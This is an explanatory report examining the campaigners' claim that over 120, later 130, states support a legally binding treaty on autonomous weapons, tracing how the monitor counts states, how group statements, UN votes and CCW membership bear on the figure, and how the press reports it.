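# The claim that over 120 states support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons

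## What the claim says and who makes it

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have claimed since 2024 that more than 120 states support a legally binding instrument, based on a count of government positions. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapons system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol added to an existing treaty, that creates legal duties for the states that join it. The number comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team of Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for such a treaty. The campaign's figure was 130 by August 2026, according to its briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

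Stop Killer Robots (2024) gave the earlier figure in an October 2024 statement to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The campaign said that more than 120 states "from all regions" had "called to launch negotiations of a legally binding instrument". It wanted states to vote for a draft resolution that would open consultations on autonomous weapons. After a conference in Vienna that April, the British organisation Article 36 had put the number at over 110 in *Vienna Conference*.

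After the consultations in New York in May 2025, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) that more than 120 countries "support calls to negotiate a treaty" containing both prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) had used milder wording at the meeting itself, saying that these states had "publicly affirmed the need" for a treaty. The monitor, Automated Decision Research, uses the mildest wording in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which describes the 130 as states that have "expressed general support" since monitoring began.

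These formulas mean different things. A government can favour a treaty in principle without calling for negotiations to start now, but the October 2024 wording implies that every state on the list takes the stronger position. The monitor's description is safer. Automated Decision Research separately counts the states that want to negotiate from the draft text diplomats have prepared in Geneva. By September 2026 there were 76, some of which had not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument.

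### The weapons and the rules

In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), Automated Decision Research uses the definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. Under this definition, a person launches or activates the weapon, and information from its sensors then triggers the strike. Software compares the sensor data with a generalised "target profile", and the weapon applies force if the two match. For example, a soldier might send a drone over a stretch of road with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle. The soldier has decided what kind of thing the drone may attack, but does not choose the particular vehicle and may not know exactly when or where the attack will happen.

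In August 2024 Stop Killer Robots cited reports of drones in the war in Ukraine whose manufacturers say they select and engage targets automatically. A manufacturer's description is weak evidence of what a weapon does in combat, and Automated Decision Research wrote that year that it knew of no verified case of a system choosing and attacking a target without human approval. Two years later Stop Killer Robots had dropped its caution and told governments that autonomous weapons were "now being deployed to the battlefield", with Ukraine as its example.

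The definition that matters for the count excludes much military AI, including systems that recommend targets to a person. According to reports the campaign cited in 2024, Israel has used software of this kind in Gaza to suggest people to strike, with a human approving each suggestion. The campaign objects to that too, because the approval was reportedly minimal.

A state that joins a binding instrument and then ignores it breaks international law, whereas a state that ignores a political declaration it has endorsed breaks only a promise. In February 2023, the United States announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. As Arms Control Today reported in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, the participating states agreed to set up working groups on implementing its measures and to meet every year, but these commitments are not legally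 binding.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published in Newsweek, summarises a November 2026 working paper in which the United States argued that states can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify it. The second point is true of any treaty, and it matters for a count of supporters because a state that stays outside a treaty takes on none of its duties, however many others join.

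The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh many considerations when they choose a policy on these weapons but seldom voice them in the meetings, so the debate can falsely look like a simple choice for or against negotiating a binding instrument. A list that sorts states by their answer to that one question will repeat some of this oversimplification.

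The treaty that the campaign wants would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. According to the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, the first tier covers systems that are legally or ethically unacceptable, such as those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The second tier covers all other systems and would limit how long and over what area they may operate.

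The key phrase is "meaningful human control", which Automated Decision Research takes to require that users understand how the system works and can anticipate the effects of an attack in the place where they mean to use it. This is why there are limits on time and area. The longer a weapon searches and the wider it ranges, the more the scene can change after its user has assessed it.

Agreement on two tiers does not settle which weapons belong in the first. The ICRC and the campaign would include any system that targets people. In August 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed prohibiting systems that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Killer Robots: New UN Report Urges Treaty by 2026* (2024). Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg summed up the discussion at the Vienna conference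 more loosely. Arms Control Today, in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, quotes him as seeing a "strong convergence" on prohibiting systems that cannot be used lawfully or that are "ethically unacceptable". Two governments could both endorse that summary and still disagree about a drone that targets soldiers. Press reports of a "ban" tend to omit the second tier.

### The 2023 appeal and the two forums

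The campaign's figure usually appears next to an October 2023 appeal by Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They called on states to negotiate a new binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapon systems", and to finish by 2026. They also described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". In its October 2024 statement, Stop Killer Robots cited this appeal and, two sentences later, the 120 states. Citing the two together suggested that governments were ready to meet the 2026 deadline.

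Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the call several times, most recently in August 2026. No such treaty exists. In November 2026, countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Much of the argument about the figure concerns where states should negotiate. Since 2014, they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and reports to the parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch says states have used this rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations, most notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

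The rule also affects what the experts may produce. In 2023 the parties instructed the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let a government work on the text for three years without conceding that it should become a treaty.

The General Assembly in New York includes all 193 UN members and decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted the resolution that led to the May 2025 consultations by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution passed even though Russia, whose objection would have been enough to stop the proposal in Geneva, voted against it with Belarus and North Korea. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations, including at least two dozen countries that have not joined the CCW. A majority in the Assembly can start negotiations over a minority's objections, but it cannot make the minority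 join the resulting treaty.

The monitor's list covers the 193 UN members plus Palestine and the Holy See, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The 130 supporters therefore cannot all be parties to the CCW, which has only 128 parties, some of them opposed to a treaty. Of the narrower group of 76 states that would negotiate from the Geneva text, 70 are parties to the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research, or a little over half of its membership.

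### The organisations behind the figure

Human Rights Watch and six other non-governmental organisations founded the campaign in October 2012. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its founding coordinator, according to the organisation's submission to the Secretary-General (Human Rights Watch, 2024). She was still speaking for Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons when it published the figure of 120 in May 2025. Human Rights Watch also sits on the campaign's nine-member Steering Committee, with Amnesty International, Article 36 and others, and is the fiscal sponsor for the campaign's charitable giving programme. The coalition has grown to more than 300 organisations in over 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. Its stated primary objective is a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

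Stop Killer Robots created Automated Decision Research in 2021 and launched it in 2022. The team tracks what states say about a treaty, monitors weapons with autonomous features and publishes briefings. It also argues for a binding instrument in its own name, as it does throughout the 2024 article that quotes the ICRC's definition. The people who classify government statements therefore work for an organization that wants the total to be high. This is a reason to look at how the team decides what counts as support, though it does not make the total wrong. Outsiders can check the entries because the monitor publishes a profile for each state.

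The Future of Life Institute also wants a treaty, and it takes its count of states from the same source. *The Political Landscape* (2025), an article on the institute's website about autonomous weapons, reported in April that 129 of 195 countries favoured a binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided. Human Rights Watch was therefore rounding down when it wrote "more than 120" a month later. The article credits the numbers to Automated Decision Research, which it describes as "a research group that tracks state support", without mentioning that the group belongs to the campaign. *Solutions*, another page on the site, refers readers to the same monitor for an up-to-date list.

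Human Rights Watch has been inconsistent about naming its sources. In August 2024, citing a different piece of the team's work, it identified Automated Decision Research as a project of Stop Killer Robots. Its May 2025 release gave the figure of 120 with no source. In September 2026, its *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credited the campaign for the number of CCW parties ready to negotiate. Someone who finds the figure of 120 on all three organisations' websites might take it for three separate findings, but it comes from a single count.

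### From the monitor to the press

Newsweek's report of 16 November 2026 is a good example of how the figure spreads. In August the campaign had sent governments its briefing, which gave the figure as 130 and linked to the monitor. The report appeared on the day a five-day CCW Review Conference, the meeting that sets the convention's future work, opened in Geneva. Edwards told Newsweek's readers that, according to Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support a legally binding instrument and more than 70 had indicated that they were ready to move forward with negotiations.

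The magazine article attributes the claim fairly and keeps the two figures separate, which the campaign's own statement of October 2024 did not do. It also gives the American case against a treaty at some length. But it says that states "support" a treaty, in the present tense, while the monitor records states that "have expressed general support" at some point since it began its work. The article does not mention the monitor, so a reader cannot tell that the figure is a running total of past statements or that the campaign's staff compiled it.

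Edwards also quotes two advocates. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favour a binding instrument and that only about a dozen oppose one. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said that "a clear global majority has spoken". Hehir's phrase fits the monitor's figures, since 130 of 195 states is two thirds. Van Rooijen's fits only if one excludes the fifty or so states that the monitor lists on neither side, in which case supporters outnumber opponents by more than ten to one.

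## How the states are counted and which ones are on the list

Staff at Automated Decision Research read governments' public statements and record in each state's profile whether it supports a legally binding instrument, opposes one or has not declared a position. These statements include speeches in the First Committee or at CCW meetings, replies to UN requests for views, and joint statements that one country reads out for a group. The campaign's figure is the number of states recorded as supporters.

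The team uses statements by official representatives in these and other international forums. It also records how states vote on the First Committee's resolutions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023).

The labels are easiest to see in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), which summarises the replies of 49 individual states to the Secretary-General's request for governments' views. It describes 30 as supporting a binding instrument, eight as not supporting one, and seven as not having declared support or a position. The summaries for China, France, Singapore and Switzerland have no label.

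The 30 supporters differ from the seven undeclared states mainly in the legal form of the rules they want. Finland favoured the two-tier approach but wrote that the instrument could be "politically or legally binding". Sweden also backed two tiers and said that the form of regulation needed more thought. Serbia wrote that the weapons "should be prohibited, or their production restricted". The team counted all three as undeclared. It counted Norway as a supporter because Norway wanted a new protocol to the CCW, even though the protocol would aim to clarify how existing law applies.

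A government can therefore want strict rules and still not count as a supporter. The Secretary-General received 58 replies from states, groups of states and international organisations. The campaign's researchers found that 47 of these favoured some kind of prohibition or regulation, but only 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument. This gap indicates that the researchers do not count every government that worries about these weapons.

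Domestic promises do not seem to be enough for a state to count as a supporter either. In 2019 Canada's prime minister instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons, but in 2024 Canada told the Secretary-General that it was unclear what gaps in the law a new treaty would fill. The team relied on the UN statement and listed Canada as undeclared.

The team does not present these patterns in the results as rules. Neither the 2023 summary nor the 2024 overview gives a threshold for "support", explains how the team treats old statements or says when it would remove a state. The overview warns that its short summaries cannot reflect "the full breadth and nuance" of a position and refers readers to the state profiles in case of doubt.

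The age of the statements could matter a good deal. An earlier count, Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), included Bolivia among the states that had called for a ban. Bolivia had commented on the subject once, in April 2015. A country can change its government several times without addressing the question again, and a running total will still include it as a supporter unless someone decides that its statement is too old to count.

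### Group statements and the Non-Aligned Movement

In August 2024, when the list had 119 states, only 30 states had told the Secretary-General in their own submissions that they supported a binding instrument, so at least 89 others were listed for statements they had made elsewhere, alone or as part of a group. Automated Decision Research says in one article that it accepts both individual and group statements for its separate count of the 76 states ready to negotiate from the Geneva text. It does not explain there whether it does the same for the 130 states it lists as supporting a binding instrument.

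The Non-Aligned Movement is the most obvious possible source of the figure. It has about 120 members, mostly developing countries, so a single statement on their behalf could account for nearly the whole count. Human Rights Watch reported that the movement has called several times since 2018 for a "legally binding international instrument stipulating prohibitions and regulations" on these weapons.

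The monitor cannot be counting these statements for every member, because it lists India, Belarus and North Korea, which all belong to the movement, as opponents. Even if a state's own position overrides the group's, that does not explain the listing of Malaysia, another member. Malaysia told the 2024 Vienna conference that the negative consequences of autonomous weapons "far exceed" any legitimate military objectives, yet it was still undeclared that August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The dates do not fit either, since campaigners were citing 66 supporters in late 2021, three years after the movement first made its call.

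The same seems to be true of the African Group, the UN bloc of 54 African states. In 2018 it urged the launch of negotiations "at the earliest". *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, January 2026) described the monitor's supporters as including "most of Africa", so some members of the bloc were missing from the list.

The Future of Life Institute, which refers readers to the monitor for current positions, accepts joint statements by smaller groups as evidence of support. It marks the members of the Caribbean Community as supporters because of their joint declaration, and Nigeria because of a statement that eleven states made together in 2021. It is reasonable to hold a government to a short text that it negotiated with a few neighbours on this one subject. A Non-Aligned statement, by contrast, covers many subjects for well over a hundred countries, and some of their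 diplomats may have paid little attention to the paragraph on autonomous weapons.

### From 66 to 130

The figure of 66 comes from the United Nations Association of the UK, which hosts the British branch of the campaign. During the December 2021 talks in Geneva, it wrote in *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* that New Zealand had recently joined 66 countries that had "explicitly called for" a binding instrument. In May 2023, Human Rights Watch told the CCW experts in its *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* that at least ninety states had "expressed support" for one. Later figures differ less from one another.

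| Date | In favour | Opposed | Undeclared | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 66, plus New Zealand | not given | not given | UNA-UK |
| May 2023 | at least 90 | not given | not given | Human Rights Watch |
| April 2024 | over 110 | not given | not given | Article 36 |
| August 2024 | 119 | 10 | 59 | Future of Life Institute |
| October 2024 | more than 120 | not given | not given | Stop Killer Robots |
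| April 2025 | 129 | 12 | 54 | *The Political Landscape* |
| January 2026 | 127 | 12 | 53 | Fleck |
| August 2026 | 130 | not given | not given | Stop Killer Robots |

These figures should not be treated as a single trend. The monitor's website, which tracks state positions, opened in September 2022, as Stop Killer Robots announced at the end of that year. The figure of 66 is older than the tracker, and UNA-UK gives no source for it. The wording also loosened from states that had "explicitly called for" a treaty to states that had "expressed support", so some of the growth between 2021 and 2023 may come from a less demanding standard.

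The counting method can greatly affect the total. In 2020, Human Rights Watch found that 97 countries had set out their views on fully autonomous weapons since 2013 and that 30 of them had called for a ban. It reported the statements of the Non-Aligned Movement and of African states separately, without adding their members to the 30. It also counted support for a ban, whereas the monitor counts support for a binding instrument, which might only regulate the weapons. The 30 states in 2020 and the 130 in 2026 are therefore counts of support for different things.

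The figures from August 2024 onward are easier to compare because they use the same three categories, but the number of countries counted was still changing. The monitor had 173 state profiles at the end of 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots. The three categories add up to 188 states in August 2024 and 195 in April 2025. In that time the count gained ten supporters and two opponents and lost five undeclared states, so seven states were new to it. When the team writes a profile for a new country, it may find a statement of support from years earlier, which raises the number of supporters even though no government has changed its position.

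In January 2026 the number of supporters dropped to 127, according to Fleck's text for the data company Statista, which a technology blog reposted. Fleck credits the data to Automated Decision Research and does not mention a fall. The three categories add up to 192 states, three fewer than in April 2025, while the twelve opponents are the same. If two governments had withdrawn their support, they should appear as opponents or as undeclared, but the undeclared group also shrank by one.

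More likely, the chart left some states out. Besides the UN members, the full list of 195 includes Palestine and the Holy See. Palestine told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it supported a binding instrument, and the Holy See was on the 2020 list of states that wanted a ban. Limiting the chart to UN members would remove both, reducing the number of supporters from 129 to exactly 127. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for one undeclared state, but it fits the August 2026 count of 130 better than a real loss of support would. If it is right, the total has grown by one state since April 2025.

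### What the regional declarations added

In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots told the UN consultations that regional meetings had been "essential in building momentum", and singled out three declarations. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed with its own declaration that September. The West African bloc ECOWAS adopted the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

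In Belén the governments agreed on the need to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. CARICOM's members were more specific, committing to work towards a treaty that would prohibit weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control, prohibit those designed for use, or used, against people, and regulate the rest. This is very close to the campaign's own programme. In Freetown the ECOWAS states undertook to encourage the international community to start negotiating a "binding international instrument". Sierra Leone, the host, described the result to the Secretary-General as "a strategic agenda for future negotiations", which sounds less urgent.

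All three texts clearly call for a binding instrument, so the monitor has good grounds for counting the states that adopted them. The summary that Austria issued as chair of the 2024 Vienna conference is a weaker basis for counting a state, because it affirms a commitment to "an international legal instrument" without the word "binding". According to Automated Decision Research, 32 states had endorsed the summary by August 2024.

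The declarations overlap too much to account for the whole rise. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, and 15 of these had already called for a ban by 2020, so the Belén text could add at most 18. More than 30 of the 33 adopted that text, including at least 12 of CARICOM's 14 independent members (the fifteenth member, Montserrat, is a British territory). The CARICOM Declaration may have made these governments' positions firmer and more detailed, but it can have added at most two countries to the count.

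The Freetown Communiqué could add about a dozen states to the count. ECOWAS had 15 members in April 2024, but Ghana had called for a ban years before, and Nigeria and Sierra Leone had joined the eleven-state call for a treaty in 2021. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the total rose from about 90 to 119. If the monitor had already credited the Belén states by May 2023, the CARICOM and Freetown texts together account for at most 14 of the 29 additions. The two texts could account for more if the monitor was slow to record the Belén states.

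Some of the rest are governments that changed their position. In 2020 Human Rights Watch recorded that Bulgaria had not supported a new treaty, but four years later Bulgaria told the Secretary-General that it wanted one, as a sixth protocol to the CCW. The team probably added others when it profiled countries it had not yet covered.

### Supporters, opponents and the undeclared

Latin America is the region most solidly in favour, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica and Mexico had all called for a ban by 2020. Most African states are also on the list, including Egypt, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Supporters also include Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka in Asia, and Fiji, Kiribati and New Zealand in the Pacific.

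Europe is split. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain support a binding instrument. In August 2024 Finland, France, Greece, Italy and Sweden were undeclared, as were Bosnia and Herzegovina and Serbia. Estonia, Poland and the United Kingdom were opposed. In North America, Mexico is in favour, Canada is undeclared and the United States is against.

*The Political Landscape* lists twelve opponents in April 2025: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belarus and North Korea were not among the ten opponents on the Future of Life Institute's list in August 2024. Both voted against the General Assembly's resolution that December, which may be why the monitor moved them. But a vote against a resolution does not automatically make a state an opponent. Belarus, Mali and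 Niger all voted against an earlier resolution in November 2023, yet Belarus was not on the August 2024 list, and Mali and Niger are not among the twelve.

The undeclared group is the most varied. Some of its members have detailed policies that don't settle whether they support a treaty. France, for instance, wants to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and to control the others through various measures, but it has avoided saying what legal form this should take. Other governments have only expressed concern. Botswana told the General Assembly in 2018 that decisions to take human lives "should not be abdicated to machines", but by 2020 it had not stated a position on a treaty.

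Support is lower among the states that speak most in Geneva than on the full list. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries most active in the formal discussions of the CCW expert group in March 2026. Thirteen of them, or half, had expressed support for a legal instrument, compared with two thirds of the full list. Eight did not support one and five had not declared a position. Nearly all of the many undeclared states were outside these 26.

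### China

China is the hardest state to classify, though it has long favoured a binding agreement. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in 2016 supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, similar to the existing one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 China called for a ban, but it soon explained that it meant a ban on use, not on development or production. Human Rights Watch still kept China among its 30 states, with a note on this limitation.

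China now backs a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning once states have agreed on definitions and on what the instrument should cover (Gerald Mako, *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Lieber Institute, 2026). It repeated this position in the First Committee in October 2025. Since China insists on the CCW as the forum, and the CCW works by consensus, any party can prevent that agreement by rejecting a definition.

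The definition that China proposes is also very narrow. In its working paper on the subject, China (2022) called the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". It would prohibit only weapons that have five characteristics at once:

- they are lethal
- they are fully autonomous, so that no human can intervene while they carry out their task
- nobody can terminate them once they have started
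- they attack indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their capabilities in ways humans did not expect.

A drone that searches an area for soldiers and attacks those it finds is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, because it selects its own targets. The campaign would prohibit it because it targets people. China's prohibition would not cover it if its operator could call it back, or if its software stayed fixed after launch. A military would have little reason to buy a weapon that met all five of China's criteria, since it would be uncontrollable and indiscriminate by design.

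*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, quotes researchers who interviewed some of the Chinese delegates. These delegates did not accept that the definition was narrow, because they expected weapons without any human oversight to exist soon, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. They may sincerely expect this, but the definition would still leave most of the autonomous weapons now under development outside the prohibition. China has also proposed regulating the "acceptable" systems, which would require "appropriate" human involvement, a much vaguer standard.

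The monitor probably counts China as a supporter. The Future of Life Institute marked China "Supports" in August 2024, next to the words "if and when conditions are ripe", and China is not among the twelve opponents. In its overview from the same month, Automated Decision Research described China's views at some length but gave it no label, which suggests the team also found China hard to classify.

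Comparing China with France shows the problem with sorting states by this one question. In 2023 France said it was ready to negotiate measures on autonomous weapons without first deciding their legal form, and a year later it was listed as undeclared. China has settled on the legal form but will not negotiate until everyone agrees on a definition.

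## What a state's recorded support amounts to

A state appears on the monitor's list of supporters if it has at some point favoured a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The list doesn't record whether the state wants negotiations to start now, accepts the draft text from Geneva as a starting point, supports a complete ban, or wants to move the subject out of the CCW, though people often read such positions into the total. China, for example, favours a binding instrument in principle but wants to wait for agreed definitions and to stay in the CCW.

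Campaigners have variously described states as supporting an instrument in general and as demanding negotiations. Human Rights Watch made a milder claim in 2023, campaigners said in October 2024 that states had called "to launch negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots made a milder claim in August 2026.

The campaign still makes the stronger claim elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) refers to "the clear desire of the majority of the international community" to launch negotiations urgently. The monitor's list cannot show this, because it does not record how soon states want negotiations. The Belén Communiqué and the African Group's 2018 statement come closer, because both called for prompt negotiations and together they cover more than 80 of the 195 states on the list. Adding the 27 states from other regions that said in September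 2025 they were ready to negotiate would take the total well past half, but those states did not say that the result should be binding.

### Votes in New York

General Assembly votes produce higher totals than the monitor does, and campaigners and journalists often cite them in support of a treaty. The table compares the monitor's two totals with these votes and with the statements governments have made in Geneva.

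| Date | Forum or source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | Should the Secretary-General collect states' views? | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| December 2023 | General Assembly | The same resolution | 152 for |
| November 2024 | First Committee | Should the UN hold consultations in New York? | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | The same resolution | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
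| September 2025 | CCW expert group | Is the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW? | 42 states, in Brazil's joint statement |
| November 2025 | First Committee | Should the CCW complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations"? | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | The same resolution | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| August 2026 | Monitor | Has the state ever expressed general support for a binding instrument? | 130 states |
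| September 2026 | CCW expert group | Is the draft text still a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW? | 47 states, in Brazil's updated statement |
| September 2026 | Monitor | Has the state ever supported negotiating from the draft text? | 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties |
| October 2026 | First Committee | That year's resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 for |
| November 2026 | CCW Review Conference | Does the state support a binding instrument? | 98 states, by the campaign's count |

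States vote on each resolution twice, in the First Committee and about a month later in the full General Assembly. Both bodies have the same members, so the totals differ largely because some delegations miss one of the votes. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, five more states voted yes in the Assembly than in the Committee in 2024: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

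Comparing a First Committee vote from one year with a General Assembly vote from another gives the wrong trend. Between 2023 and 2024, yes votes rose from 152 to 166 in the General Assembly and fell from 164 to 161 in the First Committee. The Future of Life Institute's guide for diplomats reports the committee's November 2023 vote, with 164 in favour, as the adoption of a General Assembly resolution. Comparing that figure with the Assembly's 166 a year later would wrongly suggest a rise of two.

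The resolutions also call for much less than a treaty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI Yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), notes that the 2025 resolution calls on CCW parties to work towards completing the draft elements and beyond that only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges". In December 2024 states voted for two days of consultations, but Human Rights Watch (2024) said the record vote showed the urgent need for negotiations on "a new treaty to ban" autonomous weapons.

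Stop Killer Robots was more candid about this in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), where it called the resolution "a modest approach" and said it was "extremely disappointed" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish for treaty negotiations. It blamed a few "highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the text, though those changes probably helped the resolution win so many votes.

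A state's vote on the resolutions reveals little about whether it supports a treaty. The United States opposes a binding instrument but voted for the 2024 resolution. Bruun and colleagues record that it voted against the new one in December 2025, as did Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Of the other states the monitor lists as opponents, Poland abstained, while Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. Argentina abstained, although it had called for a ban by 2020. Even if all 130 listed supporters voted yes, at least 34 of the 164 yes votes came from other states.

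### The joint statements and the count of 76

Brazil's statement of September 2025 is better evidence that states want to negotiate, because the states behind it said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of the draft text. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) lists these 42 states, of which 39 are CCW parties and three are observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand). France, Germany and 14 other NATO members joined, but the United Kingdom did not.

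Bruun and colleagues note that the statement does not specify whether the resulting instrument should be legally binding. The omission probably made it easier for Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to join, since the monitor had listed all four as undeclared a year earlier. The campaign's article on the statement, which Sharing4Good reposted as *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, called the "instrument" a treaty in its headline.

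Brazil submitted the statement again in November 2025, this time as a working paper on behalf of 44 states. Based on the published lists, Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria appear to have joined, and Malawi and Samoa appear to have dropped out. Automated Decision Research counted the 46 states that had backed either version. It added 26 more after the March 2026 session and another four in September, when those states joined Brazil's updated statement. The resulting total of 76 is cumulative, like the 130, so states stay in it after they stop repeating their position.

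By the team's count, 41 countries at the March session supported negotiating from the text, either individually or through a group. One of those groups, the African Group's CCW parties, also declared support for a legally binding instrument. Some of the 26 newcomers may therefore have been counted because of a group statement, without saying anything on the subject themselves.

Agreeing to negotiate from a text does not mean accepting everything in it, and this text has since changed. The 76 states were referring to similar versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. The expert group adopted its final report on 5 September, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons, and it refers only to the law of armed conflict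 where earlier drafts covered all international law. It also omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of the 76 might be less willing to negotiate from this version, and others more willing.

The text also lacks a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign considers this prohibition essential, and in its August 2026 briefing it asks governments to add one during the negotiations. A state can therefore support starting from the text without supporting the treaty that the campaign wants.

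Human Rights Watch described the 76 as a record number of states "supporting negotiations on legally binding rules", but Automated Decision Research says some of them have not yet explicitly backed a legal instrument. The 76 are therefore not simply the most committed of the 130.

### The 98 at the Review Conference

Stop Killer Robots published another total halfway through the November 2026 Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure of 98 is lower than 130 mainly because it comes from a single meeting of a convention with 128 parties, whereas the monitor covers 195 states and goes back years. It is higher than 76 because a state could support a binding instrument without accepting the draft text as its basis.

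The 98 states reportedly include some that are only "open to" a binding protocol. The monitor appears to have used a stricter standard in 2024, when it counted Finland as undeclared because it left the legal form open. If the 98 do include such states, the campaign's headline overstates those states' position, and the 98 cannot be used to check the 130.

### How many supporters belong to the CCW

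The totals alone do not show that a list of 130 supporters includes a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, which is 65. The monitor lists 195 states, so 67 of them are outside the CCW. If all 67 were supporters, only 63 of the 130 would be parties, two short of a majority.

Every state outside the CCW that does not support an instrument raises this minimum by one. North Korea opposes an instrument and has not joined the convention, so the minimum is at least 64. Malaysia has not joined either, and the monitor listed it as undeclared in August 2024. If it is still undeclared, the minimum is exactly 65.

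The true number of parties that support an instrument is almost certainly higher. An exact count would require checking each of the 130 supporters against the list of parties, but we can make a rough estimate. Of the twelve opponents, only North Korea is outside the CCW. Of the other 183 states, 117 are parties and 130 are supporters. If support is equally common inside and outside the convention, about 83 parties are supporters (117 × 130 ÷ 183). That would be a clear majority, though support may be more or less common among parties than among other states.

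The 70 parties that would negotiate from the draft text are a majority even without such an estimate, but they have agreed only to negotiate from it. If Finland, France, Italy and Sweden are still undeclared, at most 66 of the 70 have said that they want a binding instrument. Two more undeclared states among them would bring the number below 65. Most CCW parties have therefore supported negotiations on some instrument. It is much less certain that most have supported both a binding instrument and this draft as the basis for negotiating it.

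States counted in these figures may still want to negotiate within the CCW. Both of Brazil's statements refer to negotiations "within the CCW". Bruun and colleagues report that most states at the May 2025 consultations in New York still considered the CCW the most suitable forum for now, and saw the New York talks as a complement to those in Geneva. The campaign, however, told governments in August 2026 that the forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

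### Support reported as a ban

The clearest misreading of the monitor's figures is in Fleck's chart text of January 2026, which says that 127 countries "support the ban" on autonomous weapons and 12 oppose it. But the monitor also counts a state as a supporter if it wants a treaty that would only regulate these weapons or, like Norway, one that would clarify existing law.

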